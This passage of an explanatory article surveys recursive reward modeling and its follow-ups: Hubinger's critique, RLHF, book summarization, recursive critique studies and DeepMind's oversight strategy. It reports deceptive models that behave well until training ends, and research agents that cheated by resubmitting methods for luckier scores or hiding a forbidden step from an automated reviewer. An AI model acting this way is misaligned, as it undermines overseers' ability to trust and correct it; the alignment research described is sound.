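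The objection applies to the definition of the agent alignment problem as well as the method, since a user may have no settled intentions about a situation far from anything they know. Wei Dai offered the authors a better defence. They could argue that nobody yet knew how to align an agent even with a user whose judgement was assumed to be safe, and that solving this easier problem might be good practice for the full one. He asked only that they make clear what would remain unsolved, so that alignment would not look easier than it is.

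### What perfect training would produce

In May 2020, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would happen if the method worked exactly as designed. His paper, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), separated two parts of alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would like a system that pursued what its training rewards. Inner alignment is whether training produces a system that pursues that objective.

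If recursive reward modeling were carried out perfectly and without end, it would produce an infinite tree. At the top is a model that maximises the reward it would get through reward modeling from a human. That human consults another model, which maximises the reward from its own human, who consults a further model, and so on. In the form of amplification that relies on imitation, the tree contains only people consulting one another, so its safety depends largely on who they are and what they do. The tree for recursive reward modeling also contains models, and nobody can say with confidence what their training would produce, so some of them might be deceptive. Hubinger called the tree's alignment "a very open question".

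This casts doubt on the 2018 paper's comparison with induction, which needs each round of reward modeling to yield an aligned agent. Hubinger thought it very hard to say whether even one round would, partly because an agent might learn to trick the user into thinking it was doing a good job. He also saw advantages in the tree, which could contain ideas no human would have and strategies that succeed only in the long run. Both could be dangerous for the same reason they are useful. And if the models in the tree each developed goals for the final output, they might compete for control of the tree.

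Inner alignment is a separate worry because training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a robot learns to tidy up in homes where everything on the floor is out of place. It might learn to tidy or to clear floors, and it would earn the same rewards either way until it entered a home with a rug. In the worst case, a model with some other goal recognises that it is in training and behaves well until training ends. Such an agent would show no reward-result gap during training, so even a perfectly accurate reward model would not expose it.

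Hubinger therefore added a safeguard to his version of the proposal. The user, assisted by the current model, would look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, and training would push the model away from it. The 2018 paper mentioned feedback on an agent's internal reasoning as an option but did not require it. Hubinger could not say whether reward modeling would make this inspection easier or harder than imitation. Reward modeling might produce deceptive models more often, but also models that were better at inspection.

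### What Leike conceded

Five months before Hubinger's paper, an interviewer from the Future of Life Institute asked Leike how recursive reward modeling might fall short. Leike acknowledged the reward-result gap. He regarded mesa-optimizers, trained models that search for ways to reach some goal, as an open question, and he wanted to see a demonstration of one arising unexpectedly in training.

Leike also thought the method probably would not suit tasks like moral philosophy. The tree of helpers needs a bottom level where a person can judge the work directly, and moral philosophy may not have one, because hard facts and empirical evidence are so hard to find. He imagined training an agent to write a really good book on the subject. He could assess whether the book was novel, interesting and intuitively sensible, but real progress in moral philosophy would mean changing his own values in the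 right direction, and he did not know how to evaluate that. Breaking the evaluation into smaller pieces would not help if nobody could judge the pieces either.

At the end of 2019, recursive reward modeling was still only an idea. Leike said it was hard to test because a suitable task had to be too difficult for a person to evaluate unaided, yet easy enough for the agents of the day. Chess could work if researchers pretended that no program could recognise checkmate. An amateur would judge the positions, with helper agents colouring the squares under threat. This would show how well training works when the judge sometimes makes mistakes, but Leike thought easier experiments could show the same thing without the recursive setup.

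## What has come of the proposal, and where does Legg stand now?

Within a few years of Leike's interview, one-step reward modeling had become a standard way to train language models. The recursive form has had only partial tests, with mixed results.

### One-step reward modeling becomes standard

The method needed little change to work on text, because people can compare two written answers to the same request just as they had compared two video clips. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used the method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In 2022 the company used it to train InstructGPT to follow many kinds of instructions, and it trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year. Christiano and Leike, who had run the 2017 experiments with Legg, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

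RLHF has since become the dominant approach to alignment, as Wen, Lou and colleagues wrote in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). They cite the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT for the method, and the 2018 paper for the principle behind it, that checking is easier than producing. This division of credit seems fair, because the 2018 paper described where the method might lead but did not invent it. Legg's firmest connection with RLHF is as a co-author of the 2017 paper.

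The 2018 proposal called for new feedback throughout training. Wen and colleagues point out that live feedback is hard to organise, so developers commonly train against a fixed reward model instead, despite the risk of reward hacking. Some collect new comparisons between rounds of training, which helps for a time. Another precaution is to penalise the model more as its answers drift from those it gave before reinforcement learning.

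The recursive half of the proposal is not an established part of everyday practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists RLHF among current approaches, which depend on people evaluating a model's output. It lists recursive reward modeling among the ideas for when people can no longer evaluate that output.

### Summaries of summaries

Summarising novels turned out to be the kind of test task that Leike had struggled to find. Anyone can judge a summary after reading the book, but reading a book for every judgement takes far too long. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 on books that averaged over 100,000 words, although the model could process only about 1,500 words at a time. Leike, by then at OpenAI, and Christiano managed the team.

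A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined ten or so of these summaries for the model to summarise again, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and a reward model was trained on the comparisons. People at the upper levels read only the summaries from the level below. Having them read the whole book instead would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

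The team tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which it could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and over 15 percent scored a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the model had matched human quality for about 5 percent of books. On average, its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and many read like a list of events.

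The experiment also gave a first answer to Leike's question about how errors accumulate. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single step, and more training at the upper levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

A mistake in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error can get through. A man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the passage alone does not make that clear, so the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. A person checking the next level would have compared the new summary with the old one and found no conflict. Anyone who became suspicious could trace the claim down the tree to the original text, which is an advantage over using a single model that reads the whole book.

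Wu and colleagues said their method could count as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. The fit is loose because the model also needed those summaries to write the next one, so the method divided the task itself as well as its evaluation. The 5 percent figure therefore reflects both the difficulty of writing from fragments and the quality of the feedback.

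The book experiment more clearly supported the assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. People could compare two summaries three times as fast as they could write one. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written examples and 10,000 comparisons also did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written examples.

### Critiques of critiques

The hierarchy works only if evaluation stays easier than production at each new level. Wen and colleagues tested this with critiques. One person reads two answers to a question, writes a critique and gives a final answer. Another reads two of these critiques, along with the original answers, and does the same. A third level adds critiques of the critiques.

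They first tried this with people only, using 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent for people answering alone to 83 percent with one level of critique, 91 percent with two and 94 percent with three. In English reading it rose from 49 to 67 percent. Some of this gain came from having more people work on each question. A third-level critique draws on seven pieces of work, and a majority vote among seven separate answers got 86 percent in mathematics and 57 percent in English. Voting thus accounts for about 20 of the 27 points gained in mathematics and 8 of the 18 in English, and critique accounts for the rest.

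In the test more relevant to AI oversight, people judged answers and critiques written by two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The questions were too hard for most participants.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
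| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who judged the AI's answers scored 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the AI itself, so they improved accuracy even on questions that it answered better than they could. But the third level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. Most of these changes amount to only a few questions and could be chance, but they don't show that each further level helps.

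The gains were weak when the models judged their own work without people. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model pairs of answers to hard questions. It reached the right answer 56 percent of the time when only one of the pair was right, and 1 percent when both were wrong. The model was small even when it came out in 2024, and current models may well do better. Nobody in these experiments trained an agent on the judgements, so they test only the assumption behind the hierarchy.

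### When help makes a judge overconfident

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simpler kinds of help on people who knew that the AI was right most of the time. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could consult GPT-3.5. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have got 75 percent by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them also read arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

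The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Ten people who used no AI also averaged 73 percent, and two of them did better than everyone in the main experiment.

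Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggested that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Confidence rose even among the later participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

These results do not refute recursive reward modeling, in which the user would train the helpers and rely on them only once their work was satisfactory. GPT-4 had no such training, and experts thought only about 40 percent of the points it suggested were likely to help. But better helpers would not necessarily remove a bias in the judge. In the 2018 scheme, too, the user sees the agent's work before deciding how good it is.

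Engels and colleagues estimated that longer chains of oversight become less likely to succeed as the gap in ability between the first overseer and the final system grows.

### Can AI judge research?

Leike and colleagues claimed that judging research is often much easier than doing it. The claim now matters in practice because AI companies want their models to do safety research, and someone has to judge the results. Anthropic's post about such work, *automated alignment researchers*, describes the discussion of scalable oversight so far as largely theoretical. Two studies from August 2026 are relevant to the 2018 claim, though neither tests it directly.

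Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether AI models can tell a good proposal for safety research from a poor one. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. From the scores given with strong confidence, the team picked 92 pairs in which the researchers rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

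The judging was hard for the researchers. Their estimated agreement was only 53 percent before any discussion and without the selection of clear cases. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. This doesn't contradict the 2018 claim, because judging a proposal means predicting what an experiment will find, whereas a finished study offers data and methods to check. *TASTE* also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would succeed.

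In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents problems on which progress was easy to measure. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, with about half an hour of training per attempt. Three to five tests measured each failure, and a separate test that the agents never saw checked whether the improvement was general. On the hidden test, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

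The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues did not consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers could not. The winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck.

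Even with clear measures, the agents needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because established tests could show whether a method worked, so people had little to judge. Their study therefore shows that AI can do useful safety research when success can be scored. Recursive reward modeling is meant for research that can't be scored this way. A direct test of the 2018 claim would have people judge finished research of that kind, with and without help from AI agents trained to assist them.

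### Legg's views since 2018

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Legg what it would take to align AI systems at least as capable as people. Legg answered that people facing a hard ethical decision think through their options and what might follow from each, rather than doing the first thing that comes to mind. A language model, he said, was "blurting out the first thing". He thought training on feedback could shift these first responses and be very helpful. But a model has so many possible responses that feedback can only correct it at scattered points, so he thought the result was unlikely to be very robust. He compared the process to training yourself out of a bad habit. His examples were methods that use feedback from another AI, but Patel had also asked about RLHF, and the argument applies to both.

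Legg wanted a system that reasons step by step about the consequences and ethics of its options, with people checking that reasoning before and after release. Patel asked whether rewarding a model for seeming ethical might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects" and said checking the reasoning was more robust. He added that this was his own view more than Google DeepMind's.

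This differs in emphasis from the 2018 paper, where the user mainly judges behaviour and feedback on an agent's reasoning is optional. The paper's goal was an agent that follows its user's intentions, while Legg now described a system with ethics of its own. He left the choice of those ethics to society.

Later in the interview, Patel asked Legg which safety research made him most optimistic. Legg did not want to pick favourites, but mentioned Deliberative Dialogue, a DeepMind project led by Geoffrey Irving. In it, AI systems debate what an agent should do or which answer is correct, and people review the debate with AI help. Legg thought such work had "quite a lot of promise" for extending alignment to more powerful systems. Recursive reward modeling has the same purpose, but he did not mention it or the 2018 paper.

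He is also a co-author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper marks 23 of its 30 authors as core contributors, including Everitt, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, but not Legg.

The strategy keeps the 2018 paper's central idea in a broader form. Shah and colleagues expect that people alone will not be able to supervise sufficiently powerful systems, so they plan to have AI help, which they call amplified oversight. They would use the resulting judgements to train the model. Recursive reward modeling and debate are two ways to provide amplified oversight.

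The 2025 strategy also includes safeguards in case the training fails. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who could be a spy, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. It warns against automatically using what the monitor finds as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The 2018 argument by induction had no such fallback. The newer plan is also less ambitious in scope. It covers systems that match or exceed the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

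In September 2026 Legg became a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that he told the Financial Times at the time that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow its releases of the most advanced models without pausing them, and Legg described this as "worth considering". He also said it was too early to say that AGI had arrived.
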